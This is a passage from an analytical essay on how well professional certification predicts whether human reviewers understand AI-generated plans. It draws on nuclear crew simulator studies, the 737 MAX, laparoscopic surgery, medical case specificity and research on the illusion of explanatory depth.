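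According to the NRC's report on the experiment, the crews were delayed because a step in the emergency procedure calls for checking the steam system for radiation, and they found none. The valves were closed, so no steam was reaching the detectors in the pipes, and the absence of radiation there meant nothing. Few if any of the crews thought of this. The main remaining clue was that the water in one steam generator was rising faster than in the other two. One crew could not reconcile the rising water with the lack of radiation, and spent about seven minutes discussing which procedure to follow.

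Nine of the 14 crews eventually moved to the right procedure without a written instruction to do so, mostly by reasoning from the water level. Such reasoning is knowledge-based behaviour. All 14 crews found the leak in the end.

Crews' times also varied much more in the complex version, from 20 to 45 minutes, compared with 10 to 21 minutes in the basic one. The slowest crew in the complex version had been faster than average in the basic one, and the only crew to miss the limit in the basic version met it in the complex one. An examiner who had seen only the basic version would have misjudged both crews, though two crews are too few to establish a pattern.

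The other main accident was a loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil. If the crew cannot restore it, they must cool the reactor directly by opening relief valves and pumping in cold water. The procedure required crews to start this when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. In the complex version, two of the gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the steam generators ran dry, so a crew that took the rule literally would never have started. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports how many crews missed the limit for each task.

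| Task | Basic version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly after isolating the leak | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start direct cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Problems with the simulator left only ten crews for the feedwater comparison. The tasks in the second and third rows consist mostly of carrying out a known procedure, and crews did them about as well in the complex version. The large differences are in the tasks where crews first had to realise that an instrument was misleading.

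A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. Late in the complex tube accident, a relief valve stayed partly open after the crew had closed it. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the valve as open ordered a backup valve shut within five minutes, while none of the other seven, whose indicator showed it as closed, did so. Five minutes is little time to discover that an indicator is wrong, so this is evidence about how much crews rely on their instruments more than about how good they are.

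*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* also describes operators who followed procedures word for word without understanding their purpose. Some waited for conditions to get worse so that a written criterion would apply. Following the text may have been a way to cope with stress, since it takes less effort than working out what is happening. If so, people may fall back on rules just when the rules have stopped working.

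These failure rates are imprecise, because with 14 crews an observed rate of one half is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about a quarter and three quarters. The designers also made the complex versions unusually hard, and such accidents would be very rare. In several cases, the time limits were stricter than safety required. All seven crews that missed the limit for starting direct cooling started it within another 25 minutes. In a follow-up at a US plant, all four crews realised that a reading of cooling flow was false, but all missed the time limit when a burst of alarms from a failed electrical panel hid a more urgent problem with the coolant pumps.

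Massaiu concludes that plants should not dismiss the possibility of long delays just because their own crews have never shown any in training, since nobody can guarantee that the training resembles the conditions of a real accident.

### When the method itself is new

Nobody in these experiments encountered a principle that was new to them. The evidence on how people handle new principles comes from practice, and two cases are especially useful because the people involved were validly qualified for what they were doing.

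Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could fly it under the same type rating. They needed only a short computer course, with no simulator session. The new model's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

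MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had the right licence for the aircraft but had never heard of the function that was pushing the nose down.

Boeing justified leaving MCAS out of pilot training by arguing that the new function could fail only in a way that existing training already covered. If MCAS acted when it shouldn't, the stabiliser would move by itself, and pilots already knew the procedure for that, which was to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor.

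The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that reasoning in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but its tests did not include the failed sensor that would cause it. A failed sensor also sets off a stall warning and several messages about speed and altitude at the same time. The Lion Air pilots had to deal with a familiar fault together with these alerts, a combination that nobody had tested.

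The evening before the crash, a different crew coped with the same fault on the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor and flew on to their destination.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the electrical power to the stabiliser as instructed, but the plane was flying so fast that the forces on the tail were too strong for them to move it by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. When the FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, it required simulator training for pilots and a redesigned MCAS that compares two sensors.

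The design was mostly to blame, and better training might not have saved either flight. But the case shows how a certificate can come to cover something its holders don't know about. Someone decides that the new thing differs little from the old one, and that person may have an interest in the answer. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. A company that pays for its reviewers' time would have a similar motive to class an AI system's plans as routine.

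In the second case, the patients and the organs were the same as before and only the method changed. In the late 1980s, surgeons began removing gallbladders through small incisions, guided by a camera, and within a few years this became the usual method. Patients recovered faster and had less pain. The surgeons were fully qualified and had often removed hundreds of gallbladders by open surgery. Many learned the new method in a one- or two-day course, practising on pigs.

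The main danger in removing a gallbladder is cutting the wrong duct. The surgeon has to cut the small duct that leads from the gallbladder without injuring the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. Surgeons had injured the main duct in roughly one or two of every thousand open operations. In the early years of the keyhole method, they injured it in about five of every thousand.

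In a 1995 paper, Michael Moore and Charles Bennett analysed 8,839 of these operations by 55 surgeons. About nine in ten of the injuries happened during a surgeon's first 30 keyhole operations. Moore and Bennett estimated the risk of injury at 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17% in the fiftieth, a tenfold difference between surgeons with the same qualification.

Lawrence Way and colleagues studied 252 of these injuries in 2003 and attributed 97% of them to misperception rather than a lack of manual skill. The surgeon saw the main duct on the screen, mistook it for the small one and cut it deliberately. The camera gives a flat picture from an unfamiliar angle, the surgeon can't feel the tissue, and pulling on the gallbladder can bring the two ducts into line. Like Casner's pilots, surgeons who knew the anatomy well had learned to recognise it under other conditions.

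When keyhole gallbladder removal was new, New York State's health department called in 1992 for surgeons to perform 15 of the operations under supervision before working alone, which in effect made the method a separate qualification. In 1995, Steven Strasberg and colleagues proposed a check for each operation, in which the surgeon cuts nothing until enough tissue has been cleared away to show that only two structures enter the gallbladder. This check protects the patient whether or not the surgeon is used to the method.

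### How far varied training extends a licence

Defenders of certification can fairly object that most of these failures followed narrow training. If predictable drills produce routine experts, certifiers could require unpredictable drills. Hatano and Inagaki thought that variation, low stakes and colleagues who value understanding all help people become adaptive experts. Evidence-based pilot training is also based on the idea that variation helps.

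A Dutch simulator experiment published in 2018 tested the idea directly. Twenty airline pilots practised on a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which handled quite differently from the jets they usually flew. Each pilot made 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures and spent about half an hour at the controls. Ten pilots knew in advance which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures and varied the timing, the wind and the affected side of the aircraft. Before each new failure, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

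The test combined the failures in a new way. The right engine lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. This made landing difficult. When one engine pulls harder than the other, the aircraft tends to turn and roll, and the pilot holds it straight with the control surfaces, which work less well at low speed. Below about 80 knots, they could no longer balance the full power of one engine, so the pilot had to use little power or keep the two engines roughly balanced.

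Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. Three added power when they lost roll control, which made the problem worse. When they slowed to 80 knots, pilots with varied practice were using 19% of full power on the good engine, and the others were using 56%. The first group seems to have learned how speed, power and control depend on each other, and the second to have learned what to do about each failure.

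The varied group had taken longer to identify the failures in the practice runs, so an examiner judging by those runs might have preferred the pilots who later crashed.

The experiment also included an unrelated surprise, in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to show too low a speed. The varied practice made no clear difference to how pilots handled it. Pilots in that group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the others took 136 seconds, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The researchers included this test to check that the groups were otherwise alike, not to find the limits of the training. Still, the training clearly helped only when the new situation relied on principles that the pilots had practised.

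Other evidence also suggests that people can prepare for the unfamiliar. In an experiment with 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, test pilots reacted to unreliable airspeed readings after 23 seconds on average, and airline pilots after 43. Test pilots' experience of flying in untried conditions may explain the difference, but people who are good at this may also be more likely to become test pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a researcher, Gillen, trained crews to manage the first moments after a startling event. The trained crews did equally well in both of his test scenarios, one of them at low altitude. Gillen wanted further research into how long the benefit lasts. The Dutch experiment doesn't show this, because its pilots were tested right after their practice.

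Airline safety also counts in favour of training. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years. Better aircraft explain much of this, but pilots could hardly have achieved such a low rate if their training failed them whenever a situation differed slightly from what they had practised.

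This suggests that a better certificate could cover the grid operator's recombined plan. Trainers could combine batteries, hydroelectric stations and delayed joins in many different ways until operators got used to asking what each step depends on. The examination would then need to use combinations the candidate had not seen. This certificate would be good evidence that its holder can review plans that rearrange known principles, though one pilot in ten still failed to reach the runway after the varied practice. It would be weak evidence that the holder can review the new-principle plan. Somebody who habitually asks what each step depends on is more likely to ask what protects the lines while the voltage rises, but the experiments don't show that the habit extends that far.

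### From operating crews to reviewers

All of this evidence comes from people who were operating something, often in a hurry. A reviewer may have hours to read a plan, and can look things up or call a colleague. The pilots' errors with the throttle are therefore weak evidence of how well they would have judged a written plan for the same landing.

More time could make a large difference. All 14 Halden crews isolated the leaking steam generator within 46 minutes, so none would have failed with a one-hour limit. They succeeded partly because they kept getting new evidence from the simulated plant, where the water rose until it was hard to ignore. A plan on a screen doesn't change, so extra time helps only a reviewer who has thought of something to look for.

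Another difference is that a reviewer at a desk is unlikely to be startled by a plan. Researchers distinguish startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening, from surprise, which arises when events don't match expectations. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes using loud or immediately threatening events to produce startle in a simulator, and rare, unfamiliar or puzzling ones to produce surprise. But in the 2017 stall experiment, performance suffered even though the pilots' own ratings and physical reactions indicated that the researchers had mainly increased surprise.

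It is also hard to say whether judging a plan is easier than acting in an emergency. A reviewer doesn't have to invent a solution and can see the whole sequence of steps in advance, which a crew in an emergency cannot. But a crew hearing alarms knows that something is wrong, while a plan that contains a new and dangerous dependence may look ordinary to a reviewer.

None of these experiments asked licensed people to approve somebody else's plan, so their failure rates don't estimate how often reviewers would fail. The cases from practice show that time and calm are not enough to prevent mistakes. Gallbladder removal is usually scheduled, and a surgeon who is unsure about a duct can stop and look again. Boeing's specialists were even closer to a reviewer's position. They were on the ground, judging how a new function might fail, with no alarms sounding and far more than minutes to think. They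 considered the stabiliser moving but not the failed sensor that would trigger the movement.

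## How far general competence predicts understanding of a particular case

According to the prediction premise, reviewers who passed an examination on other cases will generally understand a new plan that falls squarely within the kind of work the examination covered. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where examinations consist of many separate cases and hospitals record what happens to each doctor's patients. The findings seem at first to conflict, because a doctor's performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on the next, yet the patients of doctors with higher examination scores die less often.

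### What a score is evidence for

Examiners treat a candidate's score on a sample of cases as an estimate for the whole domain, as the NRC does with its 75 questions. From 1990 on, Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, worked out what must be true before such an estimate can justify a decision. As *Validation of educational assessments* (2016) explains, his *validity argument* is a chain of four inferences, any of which can fail. For a grid operator who passes an examination of 16 simulated restorations, they are:

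- *Scoring*: the marks correctly record what the operator did. This fails if two examiners would grade the same performance differently, as in the dispute over the licence at Vogtle.
- *Generalisation*: the operator would do about as well on other restorations from the same pool. This fails if 16 cases are too few, or if they are too much alike.
- *Extrapolation*: someone who does well in the examination also does well in a real control room.
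- *Decision*: doing well in a real control room is a good enough reason to let the operator approve plans.

*Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* (2021) describes Kane's method as two steps. Examiners first state the whole chain of inferences, including how they intend to use the scores, and then check the evidence for each one. The same test can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. In July 2026, for example, *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* applied Kane's four inferences to a checklist for setting up a surgical robot. The evidence supported using the checklist for teaching, but not yet for accreditation.

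A regulator who licenses an operator judges that the operator will do well enough on average over years of work. The substitution argument also treats the licence as evidence that the operator understands a particular plan, and so needs no test on it. Evidence that an operator does well on average may be poor evidence about a single case.

### The generalizability model

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, can be used to calculate how poorly general competence predicts understanding of a particular case. It treats a person's score on a case as the sum of four parts: the overall average, how good the person is in general, how easy the case is, and a remainder specific to that person on that case.

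Part of the remainder comes from the pairing of person and case, for instance when an operator who knows batteries well gets a case about a battery. The rest is error, such as a lapse of attention or an examiner's mistake. Schauber, Hecht and Nouns point out in *Why assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation in modern test theory* that an ordinary examination cannot separate the two, because nobody answers the same question twice.

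Let var(p) be the variance between persons and var(pc) the variance of the remainder. If all candidates take the same cases, an easy case helps everyone equally and doesn't affect the comparison between them. Averaging over *n* cases divides the variance of the remainder by *n*, which gives the generalizability coefficient:

var(p) / (var(p) + var(pc)/*n*)

The coefficient lies between 0 and 1. It estimates how closely the candidates' scores would correlate with their scores on another examination of *n* different cases from the same domain.

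If var(p) = 0.2 and var(pc) = 0.8, an examination with 16 cases has a coefficient of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.80, which many examiners would consider good. The correlation between the examination score and performance on one new case is much lower. The two share only the person's general ability, so their covariance is 0.2. The examination score has a variance of 0.25 and the single case has a variance of 1, so the correlation is 0.2 / √(0.25 × 1) = 0.40. The score therefore explains 0.40² = 16% of the variance in performance on the new case.

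| Cases in the examination | Coefficient | Correlation with one new case | Variance explained on that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 19% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 | 20% |

Lengthening the examination from 16 cases to 64 hardly improves the prediction of how well someone will do on a single case. Even an endless examination could do no more than measure general ability perfectly, and in this example general ability accounts for a fifth of the differences between people on any one case.

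These figures apply only to new cases from the domain that the examiners sampled. The model gives no figure for a plan outside that domain, such as the grid plan that relies on a new principle, however high the coefficient.

### Good on one case, poor on the next

The invented variances are close to what medical researchers have found. In the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University studied how doctors solve clinical problems. They watched experienced doctors and students examine standardised patients, and had them think aloud or comment afterwards on a videotape. Norman (2005) recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning* that the doctors and students used much the same method. Within minutes they formed a few hypotheses about the illness, then looked for facts that would confirm or exclude them, though the experienced doctors' hypotheses were better.

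The researchers also found that success on one problem poorly predicted success on another, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka made the finding famous in their book *Medical Problem Solving* (1978). Elstein called it *content specificity*, on the theory that each problem requires its own knowledge. Many researchers now prefer the term *case specificity*, which doesn't assume a cause.

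The finding has held up with other kinds of tests. In simulations on paper, students worked through a patient's illness and earned marks for each choice. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019), in *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, report correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 between students' scores on one patient and another. Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, calls case specificity the most reproducible result in the field.

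People's relative performance still varies from case to case after they qualify. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (2021) compared working doctors in two simulated scenarios of nearly equal difficulty, with average marks of 5.9 and 5.6. The doctors' ranking in one scenario differed considerably from their ranking in the other. Similarly, the slowest Halden crew in the complex accident had been faster than average in the basic one.

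Doctors' performance varies from case to case even when the cases require the same knowledge, so differences in knowledge, such as knowing more about hearts than kidneys, do not seem to be the whole explanation. In *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving* (1985), Norman, Tugwell and colleagues gave residents and students a series of simulated patients, with some cases repeated by different actors. Whether residents diagnosed a case correctly the first time barely predicted whether they would do so the second time. Agreement between the two attempts was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Schmidt and Mamede, in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (2020), note that performance on one case is also a poor guide to performance on another in the same specialty.

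Small differences in circumstances may explain part of this. *Understanding context specificity* (2020) tested participants on a case of angina and a case of diabetes, with or without complicating circumstances that occur in ordinary practice. Participants did worse on five of six measures when the angina case included these circumstances. The diabetes case showed no significant difference, so it is hard to predict when circumstances will matter.

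*How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) reanalysed three Canadian licensing examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students, and suggested that even a single case is too broad a unit for predicting performance. Each examination had about 35 written cases, with questions on the crucial points of gathering information, diagnosis or treatment. On average, the variance specific to a student and a question was 0.1106, while the variance specific to a student and a case was 0.0195. About 80% of the error variance lay between questions about the same patient. If AI plans are like these cases, an operator may understand why the battery must pick up load early in a plan and still miss what happens when the islands join late in it.

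General ability does exist, though. *Clinical competence* (Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues, 2007) analysed students' final marks in ten hospital disciplines. The correlations between disciplines were low to moderate, as Elstein would have expected. But specific knowledge alone could not account for the pattern of marks. The statistical model also had to include an ability that students carried from one discipline to another, which is the part of performance that a certificate can measure.

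### How much of it is measurement error

Some researchers doubt that the instability is a fact about doctors. Kreiter and Bergus argue in *Case Specificity* (2007) that psychologists have built theories of how doctors think out of what is really measurement error. They compare measuring clinical skill with measuring a thumb. Repeated ruler measurements of one person's thumb fall close together, but measurements of clinical skill scatter widely because the skill is harder to define and examiners' checklists capture it only roughly.

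Studies of medical examinations often leave 60% to 70% of the variance unexplained. Schauber and colleagues take the sceptical argument further by asking how much would remain unexplained if there were no case specificity. They simulated 5,000 examinations, each with 300 candidates and 100 questions. The candidates differed only in a single general ability, which determined their chance of answering each question correctly. On average, differences between candidates accounted for 2.5% of the variance and differences between questions for 25%, leaving 72.5% unexplained. Anyone analysing these results in the usual way would have diagnosed severe case specificity, although the simulation included none.

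So a large remainder doesn't prove that people have particular gaps in their knowledge. But some studies can narrow down the cause because they collected more than one mark for each performance. *Multiple tutorial-based assessments* followed 384 first-year medical students through eight course units, with several tutorial marks in each. General differences between students made up 10% of the variance in marks. Another 36% came from students doing consistently better in some units than in others, and 50% was unexplained. If one tutor gave all of a student's marks in a unit, some of that 36% may reflect the tutor's opinion of the student.

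In *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview* (2008), two judges each marked 29 people on three interview problems. The interaction between person and problem, meaning that different people did well on different problems, accounted for 51% of the variance. Only 7% was left unexplained, so disagreement between the judges cannot have caused this inconsistency. But the sample was tiny, and nobody attempted the same problem twice, so a momentary lapse would look the same as a gap in knowledge.

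*Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* (2016) found the opposite pattern in supervisors' marks for students' work with real patients. The marks depended mainly on who gave them, and the occasion, including the particular patient, accounted for less than 18% of the variance. This is weak evidence that the students performed consistently, because a supervisor who has formed an opinion of a student may give similar marks whatever the student does.

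The dispute matters for the prediction premise because marking errors and operator errors have different consequences. Suppose half of the 0.8 in the worked example came from careless marking. The operator's real performance on a new case would then vary less than the marks suggest. The examination score would correlate 0.52 with that performance instead of 0.40 and explain 27% of its variance, so certification would predict better than it seemed to. But if the error consists of lapses by the operator, who misreads a line or loses track of the reasoning, it is a real failure to understand the plan. In the simulation by Schauber and colleagues, even an examiner who knew a candidate's ability exactly couldn't have predicted which questions the candidate would get wrong.

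### Examination scores and patients' lives

Strong evidence also supports certification. Three large American studies compared doctors' examination scores with deaths among their hospital patients. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) used the three-part examination that doctors must pass for a licence, in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) used the examination for board certification, a voluntary qualification in a specialty, in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. The third study used a newer assessment, in which doctors who are already certified answer up to 30 questions a quarter and may consult reference books. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2025), which runs the assessment, announced the results.

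| Study | Sample | Comparison | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abulela and colleagues | 1,744 doctors, 150,907 patients | Licensing score one standard deviation higher | Odds of dying in hospital 6% lower (95% interval: 1% to 11%) |
| Gray and colleagues | 6,898 newly trained doctors, 455,120 hospital stays | Top quarter against bottom quarter | 8.0% fewer deaths within 7 days (3.1% to 13.0%) |
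| ABIM | More than 4,000 doctors, more than 260,000 hospital stays | Top quarter against bottom quarter | 8% fewer deaths within 7 days, or 4.1 per 1,000 stays |

These differences are large enough to matter. In the study by Gray and colleagues, 3.5% of patients died within a week, so an 8% reduction means nearly three fewer deaths per thousand hospital stays. The study compared doctors at the same hospital, which rules out the possibility that high scorers just work at better hospitals. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within a week.

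Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings supervisors had given the same doctors at the end of their training. Doctors with high ratings had no better results on any measure than doctors with low ones. An employer deciding which reviewers to trust would do better to give them an examination than to ask their managers.

*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (2018) found that doctors who did badly in postgraduate examinations were also more likely to face sanctions from the regulator.

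None of these studies could assign patients or scores at random, so something else about high scorers, such as diligence, may explain part of the difference. In the study ABIM announced, the deaths came from the two years before the doctors took the assessment, so the scores did not strictly predict them. Some of the researchers also work for the organisations that run the examinations. But the true relation may be stronger than the measured one. Abulela and colleagues point out that doctors who failed never got a licence and so are missing from the data. Many patients also die whatever the doctor does, so deaths are a crude measure of how well doctors understood their cases.

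Everyone in the licensing study had passed, so it compares high passing scores with low ones. Studies of board certification compare doctors who hold the certificate with doctors who don't, and their results are mixed. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (2013) describes a study of 101,251 heart-attack patients in which certified doctors gave the recommended drugs more often, but their patients' death rates were no lower. Another study of heart attacks found fewer deaths among certified doctors' patients.

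Abulela and colleagues also found that doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in deaths and hospitals for 12%. Licensing scores alone explained about 1%, and adding facts about the patients, such as their age and other illnesses, brought the figure to 14%. The study covered three years and an average of 87 patients per doctor. Over that time, a score one standard deviation higher corresponds to roughly one fewer death for every seven doctors, a difference too small for anyone to notice by watching one doctor at work.

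### Many cases and one plan

The medical findings are consistent with each other because they concern different numbers of cases. Studies of hospital deaths average over hundreds of thousands of stays, while Elstein's correlations compare one case with one other. In the worked example, one operator scored a standard deviation above the average in the 16-case examination and another scored a standard deviation below it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lower scorer will do better on a single new case about 27% of the time. When their scores are averaged over 100 new cases, the lower scorer will come out ahead in only about 1 in 200 comparisons, because the luck of individual cases mostly cancels out and the difference in general ability remains.

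Low correlations alone therefore don't refute the prediction premise, because they describe how people differ, while the premise is about how well certified people do. If every certified operator understood 95 plans in 100, but each missed a different five, their scores wouldn't predict who would understand a given plan. The premise would still be right 95% of the time. In Schauber and colleagues' simulation, candidates averaged 74% correct, although differences in ability explained almost none of the variance.

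Certification can also raise that average considerably. Suppose that candidates understand 80% of the plans in the domain on average, with the worked example otherwise unchanged. If the regulator certifies the better-scoring half, those who pass will understand about 89% of plans, which removes nearly half of the failures to understand. If it turns away all but the top tenth, those who pass will understand about 95%, but one plan in twenty will still go to a reviewer who doesn't understand it.

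A certificate can't show which plan an operator will misunderstand, because the operator's score is the same for every plan. How much this matters depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. When an operator reviews many small plans whose errors are easy to correct, average performance matters most, and a good examination improves it. But an operator restoring power to a region may approve only one such plan in a career, so there would be no later plans over which a misunderstanding could average out.

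## Whether reviewers know when they have not understood

A reviewer who doesn't understand a plan can still prevent harm by noticing this and refusing to approve it. The self-knowledge premise is that competent reviewers do notice. Certification depends most on this premise when a plan is novel, because a good examination score is then weak evidence that the reviewer understands the plan. The invented figures for the grid operator assumed that when the operator didn't understand a plan, they would notice 80% of the time. Research on how well people judge their own understanding suggests a much lower figure.

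### Trying to explain a mechanism

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiment. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

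The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the same contrast. Students lowered their ratings of their own understanding after explaining how a sewing machine works, but not reliably after explaining how to tie a tie. A routine restoration plan mostly requires knowledge of procedures, while the recombined and new-principle plans require knowledge of mechanisms. Operators are therefore likely to judge their own understanding most accurately for routine plans, where that judgment matters least.

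Recent experiments have measured the size of the drop. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) also included groups who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

| Experiment | Task between the ratings | Participants | First rating (1–7) | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyers and colleagues, first | Explaining | 240 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
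| Meyers and colleagues, second | Explaining | 156 | 3.47 | 3.11 |
| Meyers and colleagues, second | Copying a text | 172 | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Meyers and colleagues, third | Explaining | 119 | 4.07 | 3.86 |
| Meyers and colleagues, third | Copying a text | 145 | 4.10 | 3.95 |
| Körner and colleagues, second | Explaining | 202 | 3.38 | 3.13 |
| Körner and colleagues, third | Explaining | 242 | 4.22 | 3.82 |

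These drops are modest, and explaining causes only part of them. People who copied a text lowered their ratings too, perhaps because they thought harder the second time. People who explained something lowered their ratings by 0.17 of a point more than the copiers did in the second experiment, and by 0.06 more in the third.

Participants also became less sure about things they had not tried to explain, with ratings falling by 0.44 of a point in the second experiment and 0.42 in the third. Trying to explain one thing seems to make people more modest in general, without showing them which things they don't understand. That is of limited use to an operator, who needs to know which plan to stop.

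A lower second rating doesn't prove that the first was too high. Körner's team had five judges score the explanations on the same scale. In the second study, the judges' scores were slightly higher than the participants' first ratings, so by that standard these participants had not overrated themselves on average.

### Telling which texts one has understood

Other studies measure directly whether people can tell what they have understood from what they haven't. Participants read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. The researchers correlate each person's ratings with their test scores.

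A 2020 meta-analysis by Prinz and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24, and earlier reviews put it between 0.2 and 0.3. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, call learners "strikingly poor" at monitoring their comprehension of texts.

Suppose an operator fails to understand one plan in five, and stops the 20% of plans they feel least sure about. If understanding and confidence are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.24, the operator will stop about 30% of the plans they don't understand, compared with 20% if they chose which plans to stop at random. To stop 80% of them, the correlation would have to be above 0.9.

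The true correlation may be higher than the measured one, because a short test measures understanding imprecisely. Participants also have little at stake, and an operator who could black out a town may read more carefully. But one cause suggested by the research would also affect operators. Readers tend to judge their comprehension by how familiar the subject is or how many details they can recall, when they should judge it by whether they can draw conclusions from the text. Restoration is a familiar subject to a certified operator, even when the plan relies on unfamiliar physics.

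People can learn to judge their comprehension better. A meta-analysis of 28 results from 2,236 participants found that various exercises improved accuracy by 0.46 standard deviations. Writing a summary helps if readers wait until they have forgotten the exact wording and have to rely on what they understood. Telling readers to expect questions that require inference, and giving them some samples, tended to help most. This is a problem for the substitution argument, because one of the best ways to improve reviewers' judgment of their own comprehension is to have them expect a test.

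An AI system that explains its plan may make the problem worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. An operator who could ask the AI system about any step may feel that they understand every step without having asked.

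### Experts in their own field

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, and a licensed operator knows far more about power grids than they knew about zips. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, tested whether expertise makes people better judges of what they can explain. Expertise made people more confident, but after writing full explanations they were surprised by how little they understood. People with more education judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar but overrated themselves on topics from the field they had studied in depth.

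Fisher and Keil attribute this to forgetting. People remember that they once understood something and don't notice how much detail they have lost. If so, licensed operators should judge their grasp of yearly drills fairly well, because the drills keep it fresh. The theory they need for novel plans is more likely to have faded unnoticed, because they learned it for an examination and have hardly used it since.

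Regular practice can also mislead people about how much they understand. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio waves behave. Similarly, an operator who has often balanced an island with a battery might think they understand inverters without ever having considered what an inverter does to the relays.

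Macmillan Learning's *Expert Failure* describes research by Stav Atir and colleagues, who found that people who considered themselves experts in a subject such as finance were prone to claim knowledge of concepts the researchers had made up. Because this expertise was self-assessed, the result may not hold for people who have passed a demanding examination. But passing one probably raises people's opinion of what they know.

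Good learners have this problem too. In a meta-analysis of 2,406 people, *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* found that better learners were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember. They tended to be underconfident, remembering things they had expected to forget. A reviewer with this habit would stop some plans they understood, which is safer than approving plans they didn't. However, remembering items is much simpler than understanding a plan, so the finding may not apply to reviewers.

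Keil (2010) notes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that professional scientists' understanding may be about as patchy as laypeople's. Science succeeds anyway, partly because scientists have learned to rely on what other people know. A control room could work the same way, provided its operators know when to call someone.

### When an expert's confidence deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement and Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds, so they expected to disagree about experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that experts develop reliable intuition when their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe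 a consensus that expertise emerges only under such conditions.

Experienced nurses can spot a dangerous infection in a newborn before the blood test shows it. People who pick stocks cannot develop a similar skill, because the price already reflects any public information that would help them.

People can feel just as certain when neither condition holds. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt he knew each one. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence depends largely on whether the available information fits together, so a few weak clues that agree can make someone very sure.

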